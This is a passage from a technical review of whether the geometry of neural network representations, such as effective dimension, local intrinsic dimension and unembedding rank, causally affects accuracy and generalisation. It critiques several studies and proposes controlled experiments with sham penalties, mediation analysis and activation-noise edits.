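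Yadav reports that compression correlates with "representation quality" at 0.69 across 15 decoders, the kind of language model that generates text. (The values in Yadav's table give 0.93.) The quality measure is the final layer's effective dimension, which is also the numerator in the formula for compression. If the first and final dimensions were unrelated and varied equally on a logarithmic scale, compression would still correlate with the logarithm of the final dimension at about 0.71. Yadav did not measure how accurately these models classify anything, so the correlation is not evidence about accuracy.

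### Local intrinsic dimension

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, return to intrinsic dimension but vary the size of the neighbourhood in which they estimate it. For each image, they take the distances T₁, T₂, …, T_K to its K nearest neighbours in the representation and compute

d = [ (1/(K − 1)) · Σ log(T_K/T_j) ]⁻¹

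where the sum runs over the K − 1 closest neighbours. In a high-dimensional cloud, most of the K neighbours are nearly as far away as the last one, so the logarithms are small and the estimate is large. Averaging over all the images gives one number for the network. A small K describes the cloud's local structure, and a large K describes something closer to its overall shape.

The analysis mainly covered ConvNeXt models, a family of convolutional image classifiers. At small K, models with lower dimension had higher ImageNet accuracy. The relationship weakened as K grew and changed sign with some estimators. A control for sample size compared two sets of 1,000 images for each model, one made up of a single image's nearest neighbours and the other chosen at random. Lower dimension still went with higher accuracy in the nearest-neighbour set, while the correlation in the random set was weaker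 and depended on K. The small-K relationship also held, somewhat less strongly, across 51 models pooled from four architecture families.

Yu and colleagues present local dimension as an explanation of why larger models generalise better, but their data fit equally well with a simpler account in which size affects dimension and accuracy separately. The logarithm of the parameter count correlates with local dimension at −0.76 and with accuracy at 0.95. If dimension and accuracy were related only through size, they would still correlate at about −0.76 × 0.95 = −0.72. Yu and colleagues do not adjust for size, so their results don't show whether low local dimension itself improves accuracy or larger models are more accurate for other reasons. The same problem applies to their finding that pretraining on more data lowers dimension and raises accuracy.

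Larger size is also associated with lower dimension in language models. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) estimated intrinsic dimension across the layers of 28 models answering multiple-choice questions. The dimension rose through the early layers and then fell, ending at lower values in the larger models.

Lower local dimension and higher effective dimension can occur together. For example, a representation might consist of 1,000 tight clusters, one for each class, with their centres spread out in hundreds of directions and the points in each cluster lying along a short curve. The spread of the centres makes the effective dimension high, while the local dimension is low because a point's nearest neighbours lie on the same curve. The findings of Yadav and of Yu and colleagues for image classifiers are therefore compatible, even though one links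 accuracy to higher dimension and the other to lower dimension.

### The dimension of each class and accuracy on new classes

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) measure dimension separately for each class and use it to predict how well a representation works for classes the network has never seen. They trained five architectures on CIFAR-10 with two optimisers, four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. Every network exceeded 99% accuracy on training images and reached 88% to 95% on test images. They then froze each network, trained a new linear readout on its penultimate layer to recognise the classes of a different dataset, usually CIFAR-100, and measured the readout's accuracy.

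Their main measure comes from an extension of manifold capacity theory, in which

capacity = Ψ · (1 + 1/R²)/D

This is Chung and colleagues' approximation, with the same D and R, multiplied by a utility Ψ, which lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 0 when the network shrinks each class to a point.

Networks with lower D and lower Ψ on CIFAR-10 were less accurate on the new classes in CIFAR-100. Chou and colleagues report on their conference poster that the correlation between D and CIFAR-100 accuracy ranged from 0.68 to 0.95 across the five architectures. The effective dimension of each class, computed from its spectrum, also predicted CIFAR-100 accuracy well, while CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted it weakly and inconsistently.

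In capacity theory, a low D makes the original classes easier to separate. Chou and colleagues suggest that a network can lower D too much by keeping only the few features that identify its training classes, which leaves little to distinguish other classes. In Sorscher and colleagues' theory of few-shot learning, a higher dimension within each class also helps, although the readout is trained on only a handful of examples.

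Higher class dimension goes with better transfer only among networks that have learned the original task, since untrained networks have a very high class dimension and generalise badly. This relationship also fails for blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images of the original classes, where ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. The networks of each architecture differed only in learning rate, weight decay, optimiser and random seed, and these settings could have affected class dimension and transfer separately.

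Chou and colleagues then tested their measures on 20 released ImageNet architectures, each with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights always had higher ImageNet accuracy. For each architecture, they predicted that the weights with higher D and Ψ would transfer better to nine other datasets. In the 14 architectures for which they tabulate results, this prediction was right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time.

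That contrast is less impressive than it looks, because most of the success reflects one difference between old and new training recipes, repeated across architectures. The measures favoured the older weights in 13 of the 14 architectures, and the tabulated accuracies show that always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons. The measures beat this rule only for a wide ResNet, the one architecture where they favoured the newer weights. There they were right in eight of the nine comparisons, and the rule would have been right in one.

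The correlations in released and purpose-trained image and text classifiers concern several different quantities:

| Study | Dimension measured | Points included | Direction of the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansuini and colleagues | Intrinsic dimension | All classes, last hidden layer | Lower with higher test accuracy |
| Yadav, image classifiers | Effective dimension | All classes, final representation | Higher with higher accuracy |
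| Yadav, language encoders | Effective dimension | All classes, final representation | Lower with higher accuracy |
| Yu and colleagues | Local intrinsic dimension | Each image's nearest neighbours | Lower with higher ImageNet accuracy |
| Chou and colleagues | Dimension from capacity theory | One class at a time, penultimate layer | Higher with higher accuracy on new classes |

### Varying the training settings of language models

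For *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small language models in the style of OLMo, an open model family. The models have 4, 8, 16, 28, 40 or 75 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. At each size, the researchers varied the batch size (the number of sequences processed before each update), weight decay, the learning rate, how far it falls by the end of training, and the amount of training text. They mostly changed one setting at a time from a shared baseline.

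Kulkarni and colleagues' main measure is the effective rank, as defined by Roy and Vetterli, of a language model's unembedding matrix. This matrix is the model's readout and has one row of weights for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. They compute the effective rank from the matrix's singular values and divide it by the largest possible value, so the result runs from 0% to 100%. This number describes the weights and does not determine the spectrum of the activations, because a readout can compensate for a stretched representation. They judge the models by next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

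| Change in training | Effective rank of the unembedding matrix | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Rises | Improves, then worsens |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Worsens in the smallest models; moderate strength helps larger ones |
| Different learning rate | Changes little | Changes strongly, depending on model size |
| Learning rate ends at 10% of its peak, not near zero | Rises | Worsens |
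| More training text | Rises | Improves |

Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that small batches lower the rank because common tokens dominate each update and push many rows of the matrix in similar directions, while rare tokens appear too seldom to counteract this. Averaging over a larger batch evens out these pushes. Stronger weight decay stops any one direction from growing much larger than the rest. Both mechanisms could raise the rank without making the model better at predicting text.

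Rank and loss improve together only when the amount of training text increases, but the batch size also increases in that comparison. Kulkarni and colleagues raised the batch size from 32 to 512 as they raised the amount of text from 8 billion to 128 billion tokens, to keep training runs to a manageable length. Larger batches raise the rank by themselves, so the extra text may account for the better loss and the larger batches for some of the higher rank.

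Across all 108 models, higher effective rank still goes with lower loss. The rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on the two measures, is −0.70. But models with nearly the same loss can have very different effective ranks. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, effective rank ranges from 40% to 80%. When Kulkarni and colleagues control for the training settings, the correlation shrinks to −0.13 in one of their tables and −0.26 in another. Adding effective rank did not improve a prediction based on model size, compute and amount of text.

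This is good evidence that the raw correlation comes largely from the training settings, but weaker evidence that rank has no effect. If the settings almost completely determine rank, controlling for them leaves little variation in rank with which to detect a real effect. After the adjustment, the correlation was 0.02 within the 4-million-parameter models, but still −0.48 and statistically significant within the 75-million-parameter models. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that their batch sizes were too large for the small models, which would raise rank while worsening loss. They caution against strong conclusions because they had 18 models at each size and four or five settings to control for.

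A higher effective rank does not always come with a lower loss. Some language models use the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score output tokens. Sharing the matrix raised its effective rank in both the smallest and largest models, from 49% to 56% at 4 million parameters and from 85% to 88% at 75 million. Loss got slightly worse in the smallest model (6.68 to 6.78) and slightly better in the largest (4.62 to 4.59).

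When Kulkarni and colleagues compressed trained models by storing their weights with fewer bits, the models with very low rank degraded most. Some 4-million-parameter models trained with weak weight decay had a good loss before this rounding and a very poor one after it. Rounding acts like noise in the weights, and networks with the same outputs can respond differently to that noise.

### Low rank and late deterioration

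The smallest models in Pythia, another open family of language models, get worse towards the end of training. Earlier researchers had attributed this to the low rank of the models' unembedding matrices. To test this explanation, Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter OLMo model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M, except that each layer runs its attention and feed-forward steps one after the other instead of in parallel. The attention step moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward step processes each token separately.

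Pythia-14M's loss rose late in training, just as its effective rank dropped sharply. The matched OLMo model showed neither change. This pattern is consistent with low rank causing the rise in loss, but also with something else, such as the parallel design, causing both changes.

In a third run, Kulkarni and colleagues trained the OLMo model on only 8 billion tokens with a batch size of 32. Its effective rank fell substantially while its loss kept improving or held steady, so low rank is not enough to make loss deteriorate. The comparison doesn't establish their stronger conclusion that low rank does not cause the deterioration in small models. The run was short and its rank fell gradually, so low rank might still do harm after long training or when rank falls suddenly. Even in this run, the model might have reached a lower loss with a higher rank. Kulkarni and colleagues also found no model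 whose loss deteriorated while its rank stayed high, which would have shown that low rank isn't necessary for the deterioration.

### Final-layer representations in the same models

Kulkarni and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the activations, using the last token's vector in the final layer. Its raw correlation with loss is 0.77, so higher rank goes with higher loss, the reverse of the result for the unembedding matrix. Model size and amount of training text explain almost all of this correlation. After a linear adjustment for those two, it is −0.01, and after controlling for all the training settings it is −0.12, which is not statistically significant.

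The representation's rank varied much less than the unembedding matrix's. It rose under strong weight decay but hardly changed with batch size, and it was only weakly related to the matrix's rank. Findings about one therefore don't apply to the other, even though both are often called the model's "geometry".

The exceptions came after fine-tuning. When Kulkarni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on mathematical web pages, those whose representations had higher rank before fine-tuning tended to have lower loss, with a correlation of −0.31 after controlling for the settings. The association was in the same direction for models fine-tuned on Python code, where model size, compute, and amount of text explained about seven percentage points more of the variation in loss when combined with rank. All of these measurements come from the final layer of small models, and Kulkarni and colleagues note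 that other layers may behave differently. They describe their results as observational because they changed the training settings and never the geometry directly.

### Does a measure survive a change of setting?

Researchers have proposed many quantities besides representation geometry to explain generalisation, such as the size of the weights or the sensitivity of the loss to small changes in them. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues compared more than 40 of these on over 10,000 convolutional networks in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They varied common training settings systematically to check whether changing a setting moved the measure and the generalisation gap in the same direction. This is a stricter test than one correlation across a mixed collection of models, because a measure can't pass merely by distinguishing good architectures from bad ones.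 Some measures passed this test, and others failed in surprising ways.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that Jiang and colleagues had averaged their results. A measure that is always right about nine settings and always wrong about the tenth would still score 90%. They therefore looked at how each measure performs in its worst environment, meaning a particular change made under particular conditions. They tested 24 measures on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and found that every measure always predicted the wrong direction in at least one environment. On SVHN alone, some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of environments.

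Across all of Kulkarni and colleagues' models, higher effective rank goes with lower loss. But in the smallest models, stronger weight decay raises both the effective rank and the loss.

A failure like this rules out using the measure as a general guide, but it doesn't rule out a causal effect, because the setting may also affect accuracy in other ways. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that strong weight decay hurts small models by restricting their limited capacity. If the lost capacity hurt accuracy more than a higher rank helped it, accuracy would fall as rank rose, even though the higher rank itself was beneficial. To test whether rank has an effect, an experimenter would have to change it without changing capacity.

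Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, ask how much a measure changes when performance does not. Most of their examples use the path norm, which combines the weights along every route from a network's input to its output. When they trained ResNet50 on pictures of clothing with one common optimiser, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as they added training data. With another optimiser at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and did not fall steadily. Cutting the second optimiser's learning rate tenfold raised the norm above 100,000. Test error barely changed across the three versions.

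Many of the measures also kept changing after the network had fitted its training data perfectly. The path norm fell slowly under one optimiser and rose about a hundredfold under the other, while test error stayed on a similar scale. Other measures were stable but uninformative; one widely respected measure gave almost the same values for three image datasets of very different difficulty.

Zhang and Louis recommend that anyone proposing a measure report how it responds to changes in the optimiser, learning rate, amount of data and difficulty of the data. They also define an instability score as the variation in the measure among training runs with nearly the same test error, minus the variation due to random seeds alone. The optimiser helps determine what a network learns, and Zhang and Louis accept that a good measure should respond to it when the network's predictions also change. They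 object only when the measure changes but the predictions do not.

They tested mainly measures of the weights, so their results don't show that effective or intrinsic dimension is equally fragile. Effective dimension is vulnerable to rescaling in principle, but ordinary training might never rescale a representation that severely. The range of 40% to 80% among Kulkarni and colleagues' models with similar loss shows that ordinary training can produce large differences in the rank of a readout. Computing the instability score for representations would require groups of networks with matched test accuracy and different training settings, and Chou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks come close to providing them.

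## Controls that separate geometry from other changes

Changing the geometry directly avoids the main weakness of comparing trained models, but the penalty or edit used can also change other things, such as the size of the activations or how well the network fits its training data. Researchers faced the same problem when testing explanations of batch normalisation and class-selective neurons, and their experiments are useful examples for testing geometry.

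### The noise test of batch normalisation

A batch-normalisation layer standardises each activation to a mean of zero and a variance of one across the batch of examples processed at one step, then applies a learned scale and shift. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced the method in *Batch Normalization* (2015) and used it to match the accuracy of a leading ImageNet classifier in 7% of the training steps. They attributed the faster training to a reduction in what they called internal covariate shift, the change in the distribution of a layer's inputs as earlier layers learn.

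In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested whether stable activations explain the benefit of batch normalisation by removing the stability while keeping the normalisation. They trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, with it, and with it plus noise after each batch-normalisation layer. To add the noise, they drew a new scale factor between 1 and 1.25 and a new offset between −0.5 and 0.5 for each neuron at each training step, varied both slightly from example to example, and applied them to the normalised activations. The offset alone could shift a neuron's mean by about half a standard deviation, and the shift changed at every step.

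The noisy network had less stable activations than the network without normalisation, but it trained much better, and almost as well as the normalised network without noise. (Santurkar and colleagues plot this result without giving numbers. Without noise, the networks reached 83% test accuracy with batch normalisation and 80% without.) Most of the benefit therefore doesn't require activations with a stable mean and variance.

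They also checked whether batch normalisation reduces internal covariate shift. For each layer, they computed the gradient, which determines how training will adjust the weights, before and after updating all the earlier layers. If normalisation shielded a layer from changes in the earlier ones, the two gradients should have been more similar in networks that used it. In the VGG network, they were no more similar. In a 25-layer linear network, the gradients were almost identical without normalisation, but almost uncorrelated with each other when it was used. The result may depend on how the shift is measured. Huang and Yu (2020), in *An Internal Covariate Shift Bounding Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, say it is unknown whether controlling only the mean and variance reduces the shift, and propose a measure that compares whole distributions.

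In the noise test, the same noise stopped the plain network from training at all, so instability can evidently do great harm, and something about batch normalisation protects against it. One likely reason is that each neuron's offset was nearly the same for every example in a batch, so the next batch-normalisation layer subtracted much of its effect. The experiment shows that inputs don't need to be stable at every layer, but it doesn't rule out that normalisation may help by repeatedly correcting instability as it arises.

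Santurkar and colleagues argue that batch normalisation helps by making the loss smoother, so that the gradient stays accurate over a longer step. They measured a large difference in smoothness and proved that adding a normalisation layer improves it under certain conditions. They also tried dividing the activations by other measures of their size. With these variants, the distributions shifted more than in networks without normalisation, but the networks trained about as well as with batch normalisation, and the loss was smoother too. This is further evidence against the idea that batch normalisation helps by keeping the distributions stable. It is weaker evidence that smoothness is the cause, because no experiment changed smoothness alone.

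*Re-Thinking the Effectiveness of Batch Normalization and Beyond* (2024) questions whether smoothness is enough to explain why batch normalisation works, and Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025) report in *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* that researchers still don't agree on an explanation. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced the normalisation layers of transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with the function tanh(αx), which acts on each activation separately and computes no mean or variance. The networks performed as well as normalised ones or better. Transformers normally use a different kind of normalisation, so this result doesn't explain why batch normalisation works in image classifiers.

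### The class-selectivity penalty

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether accurate networks need neurons that respond mainly to one class. Earlier researchers had mostly tested this by switching off neurons in trained networks, which Leavitt and Morcos argue can mislead for two reasons. The rest of the network has learned to rely on the missing neuron, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that a network has to learn such neurons. And if several neurons carry the same information, switching off one may have little effect even when the information is essential.

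They therefore changed selectivity during training. For each neuron, they took its average activation for its favourite class, μ_max, and for all the other classes, μ_rest, and computed

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A neuron that averages 3 for one class and 1 for the rest has a selectivity of 0.5. The researchers subtracted α times the network's average selectivity from the training loss. A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it, with the magnitude of α setting the strength. They trained 20 networks from different random seeds for each value of α.

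For ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the results were:

| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | Not significantly different from α = 0 |
| 5 | Above 0.35 | About 25% |

Even the smallest positive α lowered accuracy. A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when the penalty cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5, and only about two points when the factor was 20. High selectivity is therefore unnecessary in these networks, but reducing it improved accuracy only in the ResNet18.

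Unlike the measures of shape, selectivity depends on the axes. Rotating the cloud of activations can spread a class's signal over many neurons, which lowers selectivity but leaves the spectrum unchanged. Leavitt and Morcos checked for such a rotation with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which compares two sets of activations and ignores any invertible linear change. Penalised networks differed more from unpenalised ones than from each other, so the penalty had done more than rotate the activations.

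That comparison doesn't identify what else changed, so the researchers also searched for the rotation of each layer that gave the highest selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew stronger, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed and a rotation could still recover most of the selectivity.

The selectivity index also changes when a constant is added to a neuron's activations. Adding 2 to every activation of the neuron in the example changes its averages to 5 and 3 and lowers its selectivity to 0.25, although the difference between the classes is the same and the next layer can subtract the constant. In their search, Leavitt and Morcos removed such constants by shifting each axis of the rotated space so that its minimum was zero before computing selectivity.

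Rewarding selectivity in the ResNet20 also made many neurons "die", meaning that they output zero for every input. A network with fewer working neurons might be less accurate for that reason alone, so Leavitt and Morcos repeated the experiment with neurons that pass on a fraction of any negative input, which prevents this. No neurons died, but accuracy still collapsed.

Leavitt and Morcos didn't include a sham penalty, which would have a similar form and strength but not target selectivity. They also used the same learning rate and weight decay at every value of α, although the penalty slowed training. The ResNet18 needed 35 epochs (passes through the training data) to reach 95% of its best accuracy without the penalty, and as many as 51 with it. The two-point gain at α = −1 could therefore come partly from having any extra penalty, or from a better match with the training schedule.

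*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) applied the selectivity penalty to a larger network, ResNet50, on ImageNet, with α = −20 in the early and intermediate layers. Accuracy fell clearly if the penalty was applied from the start of training, but hardly at all if it began one to five epochs later. Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs didn't improve accuracy.

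Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selectivity is critical in the first epoch. However, accuracy on the training data also fell under their penalty on selectivity, so the penalty may have hindered fitting rather than generalisation. A penalty that strong might also disrupt training in the first epoch whatever it targets. A sham penalty, equally strong but aimed at something other than selectivity, could have tested this. When they switched the penalty off after the first few epochs, the network slowly recovered over more than 20 epochs, so early selectivity doesn't seem necessary for an accurate final network.

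### Eight alternative explanations

The same problems arise when the target is the shape of the representation. In the table, an arm is a group of networks trained in the same way.

| What might have happened | Control | What the control permits us to infer |
|---|---|---|
| The geometry hardly changed | Check it on fresh inputs, with a second measure | If it didn't change, a null result is not evidence about geometry |
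| The size or mean of the activations changed too | Match both across arms | An effect that remains doesn't come from size or mean |
| The intervention destroyed information | Reach the same spectrum with an invertible change | If only the destructive version does harm, the lost information is to blame |
| The readout received inputs it wasn't fitted to | Refit the readout, or train under the constraint | A drop that disappears came from the mismatch |
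| Any extra loss term would have had this effect | Add a sham penalty and retune every arm | Only the difference from the sham can be an effect of geometry |
| The network fitted its training data more or less closely | Compare at equal training loss | A difference that remains is one of generalisation |
| Any disturbance would have done harm | Push in both directions, at several strengths | Opposite effects that grow with the dose are hard to blame on disturbance |
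| A few lucky seeds, or differences between networks, produced the pattern | Use more seeds and analyse each network separately | A pattern that recurs within networks doesn't come from differences between them |

A second measure is useful because a penalty can change the number it targets without changing the intended property. For example, a penalty on average cosine similarity can shift the mean of the activations and leave their isotropy unchanged. A penalty on the spectrum can reach its target by stretching the activations while the readout compensates. A second measure computed from the spectrum would miss this, but canonical correlation analysis (CCA) would detect it. If CCA finds no more difference between penalised and unpenalised networks than between seeds, unchanged accuracy shows only that stretching is harmless.

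Activation size and mean are easy to match across arms in the final layer. In each arm, the experimenter can subtract the mean activation and then divide every activation by the same number, chosen so that the average length is equal in all arms. Neither step changes the effective dimension.

**Lost information and the readout.** In the example with variances of 4, 1 and 1, deleting the third direction lowers the effective dimension from 2 to about 1.47. Stretching the first direction until its variance is about 8.76 gives the same effective dimension without deleting anything. If accuracy falls after the deletion but not after the stretch, with the readout refitted each time, the fall came from losing the third direction rather than from the lower dimension. To match the whole spectrum left by the deletion, and not just its effective dimension, the experimenter can shrink the third direction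 almost to zero and refit the readout.

Experiments that add noise need a similar comparison. Yadav added four kinds of noise to the activations of a ResNet18 whose effective dimension was initially 9.8. At the settings that raised the effective dimension to between 51 and 56, randomly zeroing activations lowered accuracy by 0.86 percentage points, while the other three kinds of noise lowered it by 0.41 to 0.49 points. Accuracy therefore fell by different amounts in networks with nearly the same effective dimension. However, the differences are small, and two runs with the same Gaussian noise lowered accuracy by 0.11 and 0.25 points.

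An experimenter who refits the readout after an edit also needs to refit the unedited network's readout, because refitting alone can change accuracy. If the edit is in an earlier layer, all the later layers, like the readout, may need further training.

To build a sham version of a penalty on effective dimension, an experimenter could take the gradient of an unrelated penalty, remove the part that would change effective dimension, and scale the rest to the length of the real penalty's gradient. Small changes can still add up over thousands of steps, so the experimenter also needs to check that the geometry stayed the same under the sham penalty.

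An extra loss term can change which learning rate and weight decay work best, so each arm needs retuning. Every arm should get the same number of tuning attempts, or the arm with the most will tend to score best. But retuning also introduces a difference between arms. On CIFAR-10, Potgieter and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 for networks with batch normalisation and 0.0001 for those without, so their results combine the effect of normalisation with the effect of the higher learning rate.

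**Fit to the training data.** Potgieter and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks averaged just over 99.98% accuracy on the training data, both with and without batch normalisation. Their test accuracy averaged 86.0% with it and 79.4% without it. Higher training accuracy can't explain this gap, although the networks' training losses may still have differed. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) introduces a replacement for normalisation layers and similarly attributes the replacement's advantage mostly to better generalisation, not to a closer fit to the training data.

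Comparing networks at equal training loss separates geometry's effect on accuracy through faster fitting from any effect it has at a given loss, but both can be causal. If geometry raises accuracy by speeding up fitting, this comparison will hide that benefit, so experimenters should also report accuracy at the end of training.

**Direction and strength**

Ranadive and colleagues found that strongly increasing or decreasing selectivity harmed learning, and suggest that the network learns roughly the right amount on its own. General disruption would produce the same pattern, but it is harder to square with Leavitt and Morcos' ResNet18 results, where a moderate change in one direction helped and a change in the other did harm.

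*Controlling Covariate Shift using Balanced Normalization of Weights* (2018) reports that on small problems, differences between seeds can be as large as those between normalisation methods. Pooling results from different networks can also mislead, even when each measurement is precise. Yadav's main evidence for a causal effect is a correlation of −0.94 between the change in effective dimension and the change in accuracy, across 21 measurements from three networks with added noise. At the highest noise level, accuracy fell by 1.5 and 1.7 points in two ResNets and by 75.7 points in a DenseNet. The DenseNet lost about 11 points for every 100 added dimensions, and the ResNets lost less than one. The pooled correlation therefore mostly reflects the DenseNet, and no single relationship between dimension and accuracy describes all three networks.

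### Mediation analysis

A penalty can affect accuracy through geometry and through other routes at the same time. Mediation analysis tries to divide its total effect between them. Let a be 1 for networks with the penalty and 0 for those without, let M(a) be the resulting geometry, and let Y(a, m) be the accuracy under penalty setting a and geometry m. Then

- total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))
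- indirect effect, through geometry = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))
- direct effect, by all other routes = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1))

The indirect and direct effects add up to the total effect. Separating them requires Y(0, M(1)), the accuracy an unpenalised network would have with the geometry that the penalty would have given it. Nobody observes this accuracy, so analysts estimate it from how accuracy varies with geometry among networks in the same arm.

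That estimate is reliable only if nothing unmeasured affects both geometry and accuracy, which is part of the assumption called "sequential ignorability". Assigning the penalty at random doesn't guarantee this. *Representation Learning for Semiparametric Causal Mediation Analysis under No Essential Heterogeneity* (2026) explains that randomising a treatment removes the common causes of treatment and outcome, but not those of the mediator (here, geometry) and outcome. Observed data can't directly test the condition either (*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multi-dimensional and Indirectly Observed Mediators*, 2023).

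Suppose a penalty raises effective dimension by 1 in every network, but neither the penalty nor the dimension affects accuracy. A hidden factor, such as which features the random initialisation favours, also varies between networks, and each unit of it adds 1 to effective dimension and one point to accuracy. Within each arm, accuracy then rises by one point per dimension. Mediation analysis multiplies this slope by the penalty's effect on dimension, which gives an indirect effect of +1 point. Because the total effect is zero, the estimated direct effect is −1 point, although the true direct and indirect effects are both zero.

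The standard method also fails when the penalty changes a common cause of geometry and accuracy, a case that the assumptions in *MediEncoder* (2026) exclude. Penalties on geometry will often create this problem. For example, a penalty might shrink the weights, and smaller weights might affect both geometry and accuracy. Measuring the size of the weights doesn't solve this. If the analysis ignores their size, a common cause remains uncontrolled, but if it holds their size fixed, it removes any effect that runs from the penalty through the weights to geometry and then to accuracy.

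Interpretability researchers can often avoid these assumptions. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes experiments that run a network on one input while replacing some of its intermediate activations with those from another input. The experimenter sets the mediator directly, so hidden common causes are not a problem. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) surveys interpretability research in terms of mediators. Such experiments work for specific activations but not for a summary such as effective dimension, because replacing all of a layer's activations with those of a penalised network also transfers everything else that the penalty changed in that layer. Mediation analysis is therefore a poor substitute for the controls in the table.

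### A minimal protocol

An example claim is that lowering the effective dimension of a network's last hidden layer by a quarter raises test accuracy by at least half a percentage point. A researcher could test this as follows, using a VGG-16 with batch normalisation trained on CIFAR-10.

1. Before training, fix the layer, the penalty, the intended change in effective dimension and the smallest gain that would matter.
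2. Train seven arms: no penalty, two strengths that lower effective dimension, two that raise it, and a sham for the stronger penalty in each direction. Use the same ten seeds in every arm, for a total of 70 networks.
3. Tune the learning rate and weight decay with the same number of attempts per arm, using validation data. Keep the mean and average length of the last hidden layer's activations equal across arms.
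4. On fresh inputs, measure effective dimension and intrinsic dimension, and use CCA to check for changes beyond stretching.
5. Compare test accuracy seed by seed, both at the end of training and at equal training loss.
6. Stretch the unpenalised networks' final activations to match the penalised spectrum, and refit the readouts of both. This needs no retraining of the earlier layers.

Ten seeds per arm should be enough to detect a half-point gain in this network. In Potgieter and colleagues' VGG-16 networks with batch normalisation, test accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.32 points. If the seeds vary independently, the difference in mean accuracy between two arms of ten has a standard error of about 0.14 points, and a half-point gain is 3.5 times that. Without batch normalisation, the standard deviation was 1.06 points, so a half-point gain would barely exceed one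 standard error.

The evidence would favour causation if lowering effective dimension raised accuracy, raising it reduced accuracy, stronger settings produced larger changes, and the shams produced much smaller ones. If the accuracy gain persisted at equal training loss, the penalty would have improved generalisation and not just fitting. Step 6 would help explain the gain. If stretching the unpenalised activations also produced the gain, the spectrum would be affecting how well the readout learns; otherwise, the penalty would have worked by changing what the earlier layers learn.

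The evidence would count against the claim if the geometry changed as planned, by more than stretching, and the results were precise enough to rule out a half-point gain. If the shams produced the same gain as the real penalties, the gain would not support an effect of geometry. If both real penalties lowered accuracy and the shams didn't, effective dimension might still matter, but its usual value would already be close to the best one. The question would remain open if the geometry didn't change, or if the margin of error included both zero and a half-point gain.

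A positive result would apply only to this penalty, layer and network, unless an unrelated method of reaching the same effective dimension, such as narrowing the layer, changed accuracy by the same amount.

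## Editing activations in a trained network

An experimenter can change a trained network's representation of an input without retraining the network. They run the network on the input, alter the activations at one layer, and pass the result to the remaining layers. The weights stay the same, so the edit can't affect accuracy by changing how training went. It can still destroy information or give the later layers activations unlike any that occurred in training.

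### Adding noise to the last hidden layer

Yadav trained three networks on CIFAR-10 and then added Gaussian noise to the activations in their last hidden layer while they classified images. The noise had the same standard deviation for every activation. At the highest level, 0.6, the results were:

| Network | Accuracy without noise | Effective dimension without noise | Change in effective dimension | Change in accuracy |
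|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 86.8% | 9.8 | +219 | −1.5 points |
| ResNet34 | 85.9% | 9.2 | +217 | −1.7 points |
| DenseNet121 | 88.4% | 10.0 | +666 | −75.7 points |

The pooled correlation of −0.94 comes from these and the weaker noise levels, with seven measurements for each network. Yadav takes this to mean that noise lowers accuracy by raising effective dimension. The noise caused the loss of accuracy, but it would have raised effective dimension whether or not dimension affects accuracy.

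Suppose a representation has 512 axes but varies in only nine directions, with a variance of 1 in each. Its effective dimension is 9. Noise with a variance of 0.1 in every direction raises nine of the variances to 1.1 and the other 503 from zero to 0.1. The effective dimension becomes

(9 × 1.1 + 503 × 0.1)² / (9 × 1.1² + 503 × 0.1²) = 60.2² / 15.92 ≈ 228

The noise has a tenth of the signal's variance in each of the original nine directions. But it adds a variance of 50.3 across the 503 empty directions, more than five times the original total.

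In general, if the clean activations have total variance T and their squared variances sum to Q, noise of variance σ² in each of n directions gives

effective dimension = (T + nσ²)² / (Q + 2Tσ² + nσ⁴)

This formula reproduces the ResNet18 measurements almost exactly. The layer has 512 activations, and the clean effective dimension determines Q once T is known. Yadav doesn't report T, but T = 30 fits every noise level. The calculated values below include a small correction because measuring the geometry on 2,000 images slightly underestimates effective dimension.

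| Noise standard deviation | Calculated effective dimension | Measured effective dimension | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.3 | 13.3 | −0.13 |
| 0.2 | 26.5 | 26.6 | −0.25 |
| 0.3 | 55.7 | 56.1 | −0.49 |
| 0.4 | 103.9 | 104.9 | −0.96 |
| 0.5 | 165.3 | 165.3 | −0.98 |
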